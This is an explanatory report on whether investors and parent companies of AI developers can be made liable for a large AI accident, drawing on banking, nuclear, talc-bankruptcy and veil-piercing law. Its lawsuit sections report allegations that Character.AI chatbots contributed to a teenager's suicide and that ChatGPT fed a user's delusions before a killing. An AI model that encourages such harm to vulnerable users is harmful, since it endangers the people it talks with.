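Banks must raise a minimum share of their funding from shareholders, so that this money, called capital, absorbs losses before deposits do. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures most deposits and pays when capital runs out. Under a 1991 reform, a bank that falls below the minimum must send its regulator a recovery plan, generally within 45 days. The regulator may accept the plan only if every company that controls the bank guarantees that the bank will follow it. The guarantee lasts until the bank has met the minimum, on average, in four consecutive quarters.

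The U.S. Code caps the combined liability of the controlling companies at 5 per cent of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalised or the capital it still lacks when it breaks the plan, whichever is lower. For a bank with $20 billion of assets, the 5 per cent limit is $1 billion. If the bank is $600 million short, its parent owes $600 million, and if it is $1.5 billion short, the parent owes $1 billion.

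A parent can refuse to sign, but the regulator can then treat the bank as if its condition were worse, and may force it to sell shares, stop growing or find a buyer. So the parent compares the cap with what the bank is worth to it. Paying up to $1 billion may be sensible if the bank can recover, but if the bank is hopeless, the parent's shareholders do better by refusing and losing it. The guarantee therefore becomes less useful as the shortfall grows. In the example of an AI developer with $100 billion and a $400 billion judgment against it, a 5 per cent cap would cover at most $5 billion of the missing $300 billion.

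In the 1980s the Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies, adopted a policy that a holding company must act as a "source of strength" to its banks, with no fixed limit on its support. MCorp, a Texas holding company with failing banks, challenged the policy. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Reserve had no power to make a holding company put its money into a troubled bank. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1991 because MCorp had sued too early, which left open whether the Federal Reserve had that power.

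Congress wrote the duty into law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defined a source of strength as the ability of a company that owns or controls a bank to provide financial assistance if the bank is in distress. The definition does not specify an amount, a deadline or a procedure for collecting the money. Congress told the regulators to write rules on these, and more than a decade later they had not done so. Supporters of the duty argue that holding companies accept it in return for the benefits of owning an insured bank. Opponents reply that it overrides limited liability and may oblige directors to spend money on a bank that cannot be saved, at the expense of the holding company's creditors.

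There is little evidence that either duty produces money, and the clearest court cases concern separate written commitments. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that Firstcorp, a holding company that had promised to maintain its savings bank's capital, had to make up the shortfall at once if it wanted to reorganise in bankruptcy. The FDIC lost two later cases in which the wording was looser. Colonial BancGroup, whose Alabama bank failed in 2009, had agreed to use its resources to assist the bank, but a bankruptcy court ruled that this was not a commitment to maintain the bank's capital. The FDIC also claimed more than $500 million from AmTrust Financial, the parent of a failed Ohio bank, and lost on similar grounds in 2012. Like Malaysia Mining's comfort letter, the promises in both FDIC cases described support without clearly committing the parent to pay a shortfall.

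There is better evidence that banks benefit from belonging to a group. Adam Ashcraft, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in 2008 that banks in groups owning several banks were less likely to fall into distress, and more likely to receive new capital if they did. But he linked the improvement to a different power, which Congress gave the FDIC in 1989, to charge the loss from one failed bank to the other banks in its group, whether or not they have promised anything. The other banks had money the FDIC could collect, and their owner risked losing them too if one bank failed.

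A company can also fail before regulators think to ask for a guarantee. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, two days after it announced a large loss on its investments. It had met its capital requirements on paper until then, so its regulators had never asked for a recovery plan or a guarantee from its parent. The failure cost the FDIC's insurance fund roughly $20 billion. An AI accident could make a developer insolvent just as quickly, which is a reason to obtain any guarantee before the developer shows signs of trouble.

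### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear licence holders to show that they can pay for decommissioning, which means removing radioactive material from a site and closing it safely. They can set money aside, buy a surety bond or, in many cases, offer a guarantee from their parent company. Most big reactors rely mainly on trust funds built up over decades of operation, so parent guarantees matter more for other facilities and for covering shortfalls in those funds.

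eCFR's *Criteria Relating to Use of Financial Tests and Parent Company Guarantees* gives the parent two ways to qualify. The version based on its accounts requires all of the following:

- The parent meets two of three ratios: total liabilities below twice its net worth; net income plus depreciation and similar charges above a tenth of total liabilities; and current assets above 1.5 times current liabilities.
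- Its tangible net worth is at least six times the decommissioning cost it guarantees, and so is its working capital, meaning its current assets minus its current liabilities.
- Its tangible net worth is at least $21 million.
- It holds at least 90 per cent of its assets in the United States, or American assets worth at least six times the guaranteed cost.

The other route has no ratios but still requires substantial net worth. It used to require an investment-grade bond rating, as NRC's *Alternatives to the Use of Credit Ratings* explained. NRC staff now judge for themselves whether the parent is creditworthy.

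The parent must pass the test again every year. To withdraw, it must give 120 days' notice, and if its subsidiary does not find other security within 90 days, the parent must provide it.

The NRC has been more cautious about companies that guarantee themselves. In 1990 General Electric and Westinghouse, which both made nuclear equipment, asked to do so on the same terms as a parent, and the NRC at first refused. It later allowed self-guarantees, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to have a total net worth of at least ten times the sum it guarantees. The higher multiple makes sense because nobody else will pay if the company fails.

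These multiples work because decommissioning costs are small compared with the size of the guarantor. A parent that guarantees a $100 million clean-up needs $600 million of tangible net worth. Guaranteeing the missing $300 billion in the AI example would require $1.8 trillion, about twice the total assets Alphabet reported in June 2026. Alphabet's shares are worth far more than its reported assets, but the test does not count stock-market value. Under the six-times rule, Alphabet could guarantee at most about $150 billion, even if it had no debts.

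No parent is widely known to have defaulted on one of these guarantees. The test may be the reason, or the NRC may seldom have needed to call on a parent. The agency has had more trouble where it held no guarantee. When Sequoyah Fuels closed its uranium plant in Oklahoma in the early 1990s without enough money for the clean-up, the NRC ordered the company's parent, General Atomics, to share responsibility. General Atomics disputed the agency's authority over it, and the two eventually settled.

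The nuclear industry's largest test of a parent guarantee involved reactor construction. Toshiba, the Japanese electronics group, had guaranteed the obligations of its subsidiary Westinghouse to the owners of four reactors being built in Georgia and South Carolina. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017 after costs ran far over budget. That summer, Toshiba agreed to pay $3.68 billion to the Georgia owners and $2.17 billion to the South Carolina owners. Its liabilities exceeded its assets, but it raised money by selling new shares and most of its memory-chip business. It finished paying the Georgia owners that December.

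Toshiba's guarantee worked because the owners had a signed contract, the parties agreed on a figure, and Toshiba had a valuable business that nuclear construction had not damaged. But the money did not ensure that the reactors were completed on time, or at all. The South Carolina owners abandoned their reactors within days of the settlement, and the Georgia owners finished theirs years late.

### Johnson & Johnson's funding agreements

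Tens of thousands of people claim that Johnson & Johnson's talc products, including its baby powder, gave them cancer. In October 2021 the company used a Texas law to split its consumer-products subsidiary into two companies that replaced it. LTL Management took all of the subsidiary's talc liabilities, and the other company, later renamed HoldCo, took the consumer business. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days after the split.

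Johnson & Johnson signed a funding agreement to answer the objection that it was leaving claimants with an empty company. It and HoldCo promised to pay LTL's talc liabilities and bankruptcy costs, up to about $61.5 billion, according to ABI. The agreement worked much like a parent guarantee, except that LTL, the company that owed the money, held the right to enforce it.

In January 2023 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ordered the dismissal of LTL's bankruptcy case because the agreement gave LTL access to so much money that it was not in financial distress. Cadwalader's *Third Circuit Dismisses J&J Affiliate LTL's Talc Liability Chapter 11 Filing* recounts that the court called the agreement "an ATM disguised as a contract".

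The bankruptcy court dismissed the case on 4 April 2023, and LTL filed again about two hours later. By then it had replaced the agreement with two others, which the judge's opinion in the second case describes (Kaplan, 2023, *In re LTL Management, LLC*). Under the first, HoldCo alone promised to pay LTL's ordinary costs and its talc liabilities outside bankruptcy. Under the second, Johnson & Johnson, LTL's ultimate parent, would back HoldCo's payments only if the court approved a bankruptcy plan of the kind LTL proposed, so LTL could no longer call on it if the claims went back to the ordinary courts.

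HoldCo was also worth less than before, because in January 2023 it had transferred its consumer business to its own parent as part of a long-planned separation of that business from the group. Kaplan accepted evidence that the transfer had nothing to do with the bankruptcies. HoldCo still had investments worth an estimated $29.9 billion, or $22.3 billion in a forced sale. Even an innocent reorganisation can move assets out of a guarantor, so a beneficiary needs either a promise from the group's top company or limits on what the guarantor may transfer.

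The companies could replace the agreement because its only signatories were LTL, HoldCo and Johnson & Johnson, which all belonged to the same group. The parties to a contract can normally end it by consent, and the claimants had no right to veto the change. LTL argued that the change was necessary because the appeals court's ruling had cast doubt on whether the old agreement was still enforceable. But the court had dismissed LTL's first case because its financial support was too strong, so LTL also had a reason to want a weaker agreement.

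A bankrupt company generally needs the court's permission to give up a major asset, but LTL was outside bankruptcy for about two hours that day. Fraudulent-transfer law also lets creditors ask a court to undo a transaction if the company gave away assets for too little while insolvent or meant to keep them from creditors. Lawyers for some claimants alleged a fraudulent transfer. Proving insolvency would have been difficult, because LTL could still pay its debts with HoldCo's money, and proving intent usually takes years. Kaplan dismissed the second case in July 2023 without ruling on that claim. He found that LTL was still not in sufficiently immediate financial distress, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal a year later.

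A trustee for the claimants with a veto over changes would have prevented the swap. The coal rule gives the regulator a similar veto. A corporate guarantor must notify both the miner and the regulator before it cancels, and the cancellation takes effect only if the regulator accepts it. Once the land has been disturbed, the regulator may accept only after the miner has found suitable replacement security.

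A trustee would have faced a hard choice in the talc case because the claimants disagreed. Law firms representing nearly 60,000 of them supported the second bankruptcy, which offered a trust worth $8.9 billion, while others fought for jury trials. Victims of an AI accident might be divided in the same way, between those who want quick payment and those who expect to win more in court. The trust deed would need a voting rule or a requirement that a court approve any reduction.

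The claimants probably lost little from the weaker agreements, because Johnson & Johnson was itself a defendant in many of the cases. It tried a third bankruptcy through another subsidiary, which a Texas court rejected in March 2025, and then went back to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts. People harmed by an AI developer might have no similar claim against Amazon or Google, so they could lose far more if a guarantee were cancelled.

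## Can a court make a backer pay by piercing the corporate veil?

People who hold no guarantee can still ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owner and making the owner pay what the company owes. Veil-piercing is only a way to collect a debt, so claimants must first prove that the developer owes them one. If they then win against the owner, it can be liable for everything the developer left unpaid, without the cap that a guarantor would have negotiated. Courts pierce the veil only when an owner has abused the company's separate existence, which an investor does not do simply by putting money into a risky business.

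### The usual American test

In the United States, veil-piercing is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. The wording of the test varies, but claimants usually have to prove that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no existence of its own, and that the owner used it to commit a fraud or an injustice. Neither owning all the shares nor putting the owner's executives on the board is enough.

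Judges look for signs that the owner did not treat the company as separate. The owner may have paid its own bills from the company's account, moved money out when creditors appeared, or never held board meetings or kept records. Judges also consider whether the company was undercapitalised, meaning it had too little money for the business it was entering.

Some of these signs count for more than others. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, found that courts pierced in 85 per cent of the cases where they saw no real separation between company and shareholder, 73 per cent where they found undercapitalisation and 67 per cent where the company had ignored formalities. The rate was 96 per cent where they called the company its owner's "alter ego", but judges mostly use that phrase after they have decided to pierce.

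Delaware's approach matters most for AI because Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are both Delaware companies, and courts often apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated. Thompson noted, however, that a state might insist on its own law to protect residents. According to Sidley's *The Court of Chancery Breaks New Ground in Allowing “Reverse” Veil Piercing*, Delaware judges consider whether the company was insolvent or undercapitalised, whether its funds were mixed with the owner's, whether it neglected corporate formalities and whether it is "simply a façade for the owner". No single factor is decisive, and the claimant must also show that the owner used the corporate form for fraud or injustice.

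Delaware is strict about that last requirement. In 1989 a federal judge applying its law required "fraud or something like it" in the owner's use of the company itself, and held that the wrong behind the original lawsuit does not count. A person hurt in an AI accident therefore could not rely on the unfairness of going unpaid, since that happens to every creditor of an insolvent company.

A 2021 Delaware case illustrates what might be enough to pierce the veil. Former shareholders of SourceHOV Holdings won a judgment for the fair value of their shares after a merger with Exela Technologies, but SourceHOV did not pay. They alleged that the group had routed its subsidiaries' money past SourceHOV and up to Exela, leaving SourceHOV with nothing. The court let them pursue Exela and the subsidiaries, according to Justia's summary of *Manichaean Capital, LLC v. Exela Technologies, Inc*. An AI backer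 that stripped a developer of its assets after an accident would run a similar risk.

### United States v. Bestfoods

The US Supreme Court considered the liability of parent companies in a pollution case. Caddell's *United States v. Bestfoods* recounts that the Ott Chemical Company contaminated its plant in Muskegon, Michigan, from 1957 to 1972. CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, bought the business in the 1960s and held it as a wholly owned subsidiary. The two companies shared some directors and officers. The subsidiary was defunct by the time the federal government sued for the cost of the clean-up, so the government pursued CPC under the Superfund law of 1980. That law requires anyone who "owned or operated" a facility when the pollution happened to pay to clean it up.

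The trial judge held CPC liable because it had taken an active part in its subsidiary's business. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that a parent was liable only if a court could pierce the veil. In June 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches.

It first held that the Superfund law had not changed the ordinary rule that a parent does not owe its subsidiary's clean-up costs merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary. The government has to pierce the veil, which requires proof that the parent misused the corporate form for a wrongful purpose, as Reed Smith (1998) explained to clients.

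The second holding was that a parent is directly liable, even if the court does not pierce the veil, when it operated the polluting facility itself. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*, written by the firm that represented Bestfoods, stresses the difference between running the subsidiary and running the facility. A parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. Executives who work for both companies may also make decisions for the subsidiary, and courts presume that they do so on the subsidiary's behalf. To be an operator, the parent must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution".

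One CPC employee, G.R.D. Williams, might have crossed that line. He was CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs and held no post at the subsidiary, yet he had played "a conspicuous part in dealing with the toxic risks" from the plant. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to examine what he had done.

Courts still apply the second holding. Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020) describes a federal appeals court's ruling on a Second World War chromium plant. The government had regulated production and controlled who received the chromium, but the court held that it had not operated the plant, because it had not run the work that caused the pollution. By the same reasoning, a cloud company would not be running a lab's safety work merely because it bought much of the lab's output or supplied most of its computers.

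If an Alphabet executive with no job at Google DeepMind ordered the lab to skip a safety test, that would resemble what Williams was accused of, while approving the lab's annual budget would not. But the Supreme Court was interpreting the word "operator" in a pollution statute, and American law has no equivalent statute making the operator of an AI model pay for damage. Someone suing a backer over its own acts would have to rely mainly on general negligence and product liability law. The first holding carries over more easily because it rests on ordinary company law. It also gave parent companies firmer protection than some lower courts had allowed, and economists have since studied whether their subsidiaries polluted more as a result.

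### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson searched the legal database Westlaw and collected 1,583 American veil-piercing decisions made up to the end of 1985. In *Veil-Piercing* (Texas Law Review, 2010), Oh repeated the exercise with broader search terms and 2,908 cases decided up to 2006.

| | Decisions up to 1985 | Decisions up to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,583 | 2,908 |
| Court pierced the veil | 40.2% | 48.5% |
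| Contract claims | 42.0% | Below tort |
| Tort claims | 31.0% | Above contract |
| Owner was another company | 37.2% | 41.2% |
| Owner was an individual | 43.1% | 51.7% |
| Company had public shareholders | 0 of 9 | 0 of 4 |

Thompson found that claimants did worse in tort, the law of wrongful injury, than in contract. Most scholars had expected the reverse, because accident victims, unlike lenders, cannot ask for a guarantee in advance. Tort claimants trying to reach a parent through its subsidiary won less than a quarter of the time. Thompson's explanation is that judges developed their list of warning signs in contract disputes. A supplier can complain that the owner misled it about the company's finances, but an injured pedestrian has never dealt with the company. Judges therefore often find none of those signs in injury cases and leave the owner's limited liability in place.

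Oh found the opposite order, although the gap was smaller than scholars had expected. He treated fraud as its own category, which had the highest success rate of any civil claim, whereas Thompson had distributed fraud cases among the other categories. The two samples also contain different cases, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the categories. Either way, people harmed by an AI model should not expect a court to be generous just because they had no chance to bargain.

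The results for large companies are more consistent. Neither researcher found a court that had made public shareholders pay their company's debts, and both found that individual owners lost more often than corporate ones. Oh also cites John Matheson's study of 360 parent-subsidiary cases from 1990 to early 2008, in which courts pierced the veil only 20.6 per cent of the time. Governments did better than private claimants in Thompson's sample, winning 58 per cent of their 218 cases, often because a statute gave the court a reason to pierce. A state attorney general suing under an AI law might have the same advantage, but only if the law showed that legislators wanted owners to pay.

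These percentages don't measure the chance that a particular AI backer would lose. Both researchers counted only written decisions on Westlaw, so they missed disputes that the parties settled or never took to court. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, claimants would clearly win 5 and clearly lose 85, and the other 10 could go either way. The parties settle or drop the clear ones and litigate the other 10, of which claimants win 5. The published success rate is then 50 per cent, although claimants had a good case in only about 10 of the original 100. A rate near one half may therefore reflect which cases people choose to litigate rather than how strict the test is. Oh's study also left out cases that ended before trial, when many weak claims fail.

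Some researchers have tried to get round this problem. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, used federal trial court records to follow cases, and Oh reports that about two-thirds of those with a veil-piercing claim settled. Boyd and Hoffman write that companies can do very little to avoid the doctrine, "apart from being very big". Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, studied more than 300 successful claims. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owner had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company. If a court pierced the veil against an AI backer that had done neither, the case would be unusual among successful claims.

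### England after Prest

English courts are stricter still, which matters because DeepMind's original company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is English. The leading case is *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), in which Yasmin Prest sought five homes in Britain as part of her divorce from Michael Prest. Legal title to the homes belonged to one of a group of companies that he wholly owned and controlled. The UK Supreme Court ordered the companies to transfer the properties to her without piercing the veil. It found that the companies held the homes on trust for him, so the homes were his under ordinary property law.

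Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, used the case to narrow the doctrine. He separated concealment from evasion, as IndiaCorpLaw's *Petrodel v Prest* (2013) sets out. In concealment cases, a company hides who really acted or owns something, and the court finds out the truth. Only evasion justifies piercing the veil. In evasion cases, someone already under a legal obligation deliberately uses a company they control to obstruct enforcement of that obligation. For example, in a 1930s case, a former managing director who had promised not to take his old employer's customers set up a company to do it for him. Some of the other justices doubted that every case would fit these two categories, and the court did not need the theory to decide the appeal. English judges have still treated it as the starting point.

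This offers almost no help to the victims of a future accident. If a parent puts a dangerous business in a subsidiary before anything goes wrong, it has no existing obligation to evade. In 1990, in a case brought by asbestos victims against Cape Industries, the Court of Appeal accepted that a group may arrange its companies so that future liabilities fall on one of them. Moving assets out of reach after an accident would be different, because the obligation to victims would already exist.

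### Applying the test to AI backers

Alphabet is the backer most exposed to veil-piercing, but claimants would need it least there, because many of them could sue Google directly. Veil-piercing would matter if the only company at fault were a small subsidiary. Alphabet plainly controls its subsidiaries, and claimants could cite shared staff, computers and branding as evidence that the subsidiary did not operate as a separate company. They would still need evidence of abuse, which an American court might find if Alphabet moved its riskiest model into a new company with little money while Google kept the income. SpaceX is in a similar position with xAI.

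Claimants would probably fail against Microsoft or Amazon at the first step, because neither controls the lab it has invested in. Thompson found only six cases against passive shareholders, and the courts refused to pierce the veil in five. Amazon can have great influence over a lab that badly needs its computers, but the lab still makes its own decisions, and judges rarely treat a supplier's hard bargaining as ownership control.

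Payments between Amazon and Anthropic give claimants a better argument. If a struggling lab paid an investor far more than the market price for computing, its creditors could argue that the investor was siphoning off its assets. Paying a fair price for computing that the lab uses is not siphoning. Even if the price were inflated, creditors could more easily challenge the excess as a fraudulent transfer, because they would not have to prove that Amazon controlled Anthropic.

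Courts have been most protective of shareholders in listed companies, and Anthropic is now listed. According to Thompson, this is because public markets could not work well without limited liability. If shareholders could owe a company's debts, buyers would have to worry about how rich the other shareholders were, since the rich ones would end up paying. Listed companies tend to have audited accounts and proper board records, so the usual signs of abuse are missing.

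A stock market listing does not protect a company from the debts of its subsidiaries. Oh found successful piercing claims against subsidiaries of listed parents. Alphabet's listing protects its shareholders but does not stop claimants from piercing a subsidiary to reach Alphabet. Claimants might also pierce a thinly funded Anthropic subsidiary to reach Anthropic, or OpenAI OpCo to reach OpenAI Group PBC, but they would then need a second piercing claim to reach Amazon or Microsoft.

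The control requirement also makes it harder for claimants to reach Amazon and Google, which have the money. The founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the power at Anthropic, so a court that did look behind the company would have more reason to hold the founders liable, and they could not pay a $300 billion shortfall.

### Could a lab with tens of billions be undercapitalised?

Whether a company has enough capital depends on what it might have to pay for. Thompson quotes the 1940s legal scholar Henry Ballantine, who wrote that shareholders should put in capital "reasonably adequate for its prospective liabilities". By that standard, $100 billion may be too little for a company whose product could cause $400 billion of damage. Claimants could also quote Anthropic's warnings to investors, which would make it hard for the company to argue that nobody had foreseen a loss it could not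 pay. Ballantine also wrote that the capital should be "unincumbered", meaning free of other claims, and Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power far exceed its cash.

Hardly any company could pay for the worst accident it might cause, and many that run chemical plants, dams and airlines could not. If that made a company undercapitalised, limited liability would disappear in the industries where investors most want it. A judge would more likely ask whether the company had enough to cover the losses that a business of its kind should expect.

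The two approaches can give opposite answers. If a lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $400 billion accident, its expected loss is $4 billion a year, which $100 billion would cover for 25 years. But if the accident happened, a lab with $100 billion could pay only a quarter of the damages. Nobody has reliable figures for the probability, and courts have no agreed formula for turning a probability into a capital requirement. Offshore and nuclear regulators do set such amounts, because legislatures gave them the job and engineers can estimate the cost.

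Judges have been reluctant to pierce the veil just because a company carries little insurance. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. Its owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with a couple of cabs and only the minimum insurance the state required. New York's highest court refused to pierce the veil on that ground alone, and suggested that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low. No American legislature has set an insurance minimum for AI developers, so a lab has no such requirement to violate.

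Insurance can also count as capital. In *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corp.* (1992), a parent company had financed its trucking subsidiary mostly with loans, and an injured motorcyclist argued that this left the subsidiary undercapitalised. A federal appeals court held that the subsidiary's $11 million of liability insurance made it financially responsible, even though one of its insurers later failed. AI labs could not rely on this decision as easily, because OpenAI reportedly had little cover in 2025, so they would have to point to their cash instead.

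Courts also disagree about when to measure a company's capital. Some look at its initial funding, others at what it had when the harm occurred, and others at whether the owners later drained it. Anthropic would do well on most of these tests, because its investors have put in more than $100 billion and it has spent the money on its business. A new subsidiary with $50 million that released a powerful model would do badly on all of them.

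Even if a court found an AI developer undercapitalised, most backers would not be liable. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl had drowned at a public swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. California's Supreme Court said that owners may be personally liable if they provide too little capital and take an active part in running the business. Amazon has provided a great deal of capital and does not run Anthropic. Thompson found undercapitalisation in only 12 of 226 tort decisions, although courts pierced the veil in 9 of those 12.

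Thompson concluded that any better treatment for tort victims will probably have to come from legislation or from outside company law. Legislatures have made ordinary shareholders pay before. Federal law once required shareholders of a failed bank to contribute beyond their original investment. In 1944 the Supreme Court applied that rule to the shareholders of a holding company, apparently several thousand people, so that they could not escape it by owning the bank indirectly. Until 1931, California went further and made each shareholder liable for the company's debts in proportion to its stake. Under that rule, the technology company in the first section's example, which owned 15 per cent of the developer, would owe $45 billion of the missing $300 billion, whether or not it had any control over the developer.

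## When is a backer liable for its own conduct?

Claimants who cannot pierce the corporate veil can still sue a backer for its own conduct. They don't have to show that the backer abused the developer's separate existence, and the developer need not be insolvent, but they must prove that the backer itself did wrong. People suing AI backers have argued that the backer supplied a faulty part of the product, knowingly helped the developer do harm, or approved a release it should have stopped. None of these claims is known to have reached a verdict.

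### Google and Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023. He killed himself the following February, after months of conversations, mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders, Google and Alphabet.

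In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

Garcia alleged that the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to set up Character Technologies and, Garcia alleged, built its app on a model first made at Google. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing, including its TPU chips, in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal, rehired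 the founders and gave up the note.

Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and doing so made the product defective. Google argued that none of its proprietary parts had gone into the app. Conway agreed that Garcia would have no component claim if the start-up had merely used technology that Google had made public, like LaMDA's. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway held that these allegations were enough. She contrasted them with a case in which designing car seats jointly with a car maker did not by itself amount to taking a substantial part in building them into the car.

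The claim for aiding and abetting required a wrong by Character Technologies, Google's actual knowledge of it rather than mere disregard of warning signs, and substantial help from Google beyond routine business services. Conway found it plausible that Google knew the app was defective, because Google's own staff had reported on the dangers of LaMDA. She distinguished Google's services from those in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for aiding Islamic State. Anyone could use those networks, whereas Google sold its services only to sophisticated customers and, according to Garcia, tailored them to this start-up's needs.

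The finding on knowledge was the weaker of the two. The views of Google's staff on LaMDA in 2021 are weak evidence about an app that a different company was running two years later. The law professor Eric Goldman noted in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not yet consider evidence of any fixes made in between, which might have changed the result.

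Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google also said that it had only a licence and no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Having no stake is a defence to a claim based on ownership, but Garcia's claims depended on what Google had supplied. She had dropped Alphabet, Google's parent, from the case before the ruling, so Conway did not consider whether it could be liable.

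Conway refused Google and the other defendants an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether Google had done anything wrong. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but aren't bound by it.

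Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing on a scale few customers get, so a claimant could use the same argument about tailored services. The rest of the argument would be harder to make, because Anthropic develops its own models. To prove aiding and abetting, the claimant would also need evidence that the supplier actually knew the model was defective.

European claimants will not always need such evidence. Under the EU's new product liability directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable without fault, and software can be a component. A backer that contributes a defective model to a lab's product might therefore have to compensate an injured consumer even if it took every reasonable precaution.

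### Microsoft and the Adams estate

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. That December her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft in a California state court. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg's delusion that his mother was spying on him, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*. It also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety tests on GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google, and that Microsoft had approved the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". This was the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft.

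The estate is suing Microsoft for its alleged part in the decision and for profiting from the result. Two facts outside the complaint may help the estate. Carrier Management (2025) reported that OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment" in the system card for GPT-4o, the safety document it published with the model. Microsoft and OpenAI had also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. But the acknowledgement does not prove that Microsoft knew the tests had been cut short or could have stopped the launch. Microsoft did not immediately respond when Collins and colleagues asked for comment, and OpenAI's statement did not address the merits.

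In February 2026 a judge coordinated the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to the order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Adams's estate and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, had opposed the move. By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. No ruling on Microsoft's own liability has been reported.

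Soelberg's estate brought a separate case in federal court in late December 2025 and did not name Microsoft as a defendant. OpenAI argued that the federal court should stand aside for the state case, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a page by the estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman, lists the case as active and includes ten "John Doe Investors" among the defendants. This placeholder lets claimants add people later if they discover who was responsible. The Raine family's amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* uses the same placeholder, and Adams's estate also sued unnamed investors.

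Most later claimants have sued only OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people did so in September 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Florida's attorney general named OpenAI companies and Altman in June. The complaint in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), filed the same month, describes Microsoft's role but does not make it a defendant. ChatGPT users are suing Microsoft in a proposed class action, but that dispute is about cloud computing and competition, not safety, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

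OpenAI can probably pay damages for individual deaths, so plaintiffs have little reason to also sue Microsoft, whose fault is harder to prove. If an accident bankrupted OpenAI, Microsoft would become a much more attractive defendant, and lawyers would look closely at every meeting its staff had attended.

### When a parent takes on a duty of care

English courts have developed the clearest rules on when a parent's involvement in safety makes it liable. In 1990, the Court of Appeal rejected a veil-piercing claim against the asbestos company Cape, but in 2012, in *Chandler v Cape*, it held Cape liable without piercing the veil.

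David Chandler had worked for a Cape subsidiary for about 18 months between 1959 and 1962, loading bricks near a factory that leaked asbestos dust. He learned in 2007 that he had asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed, and its insurance had excluded the disease. The court held that Cape itself had owed him a duty of care, because it had employed a group medical adviser, knew more about asbestos than the subsidiary did, and knew that dust was escaping. Lady Justice Arden said a parent may owe such a duty when:

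- it is in the same business as the subsidiary in the relevant respect;
- it has, or ought to have, superior knowledge of health and safety in the industry;
- it knew, or ought to have known, that the subsidiary's system of work was unsafe; and
- it ought to have foreseen that the subsidiary or its employees would rely on it to use that knowledge to protect them.

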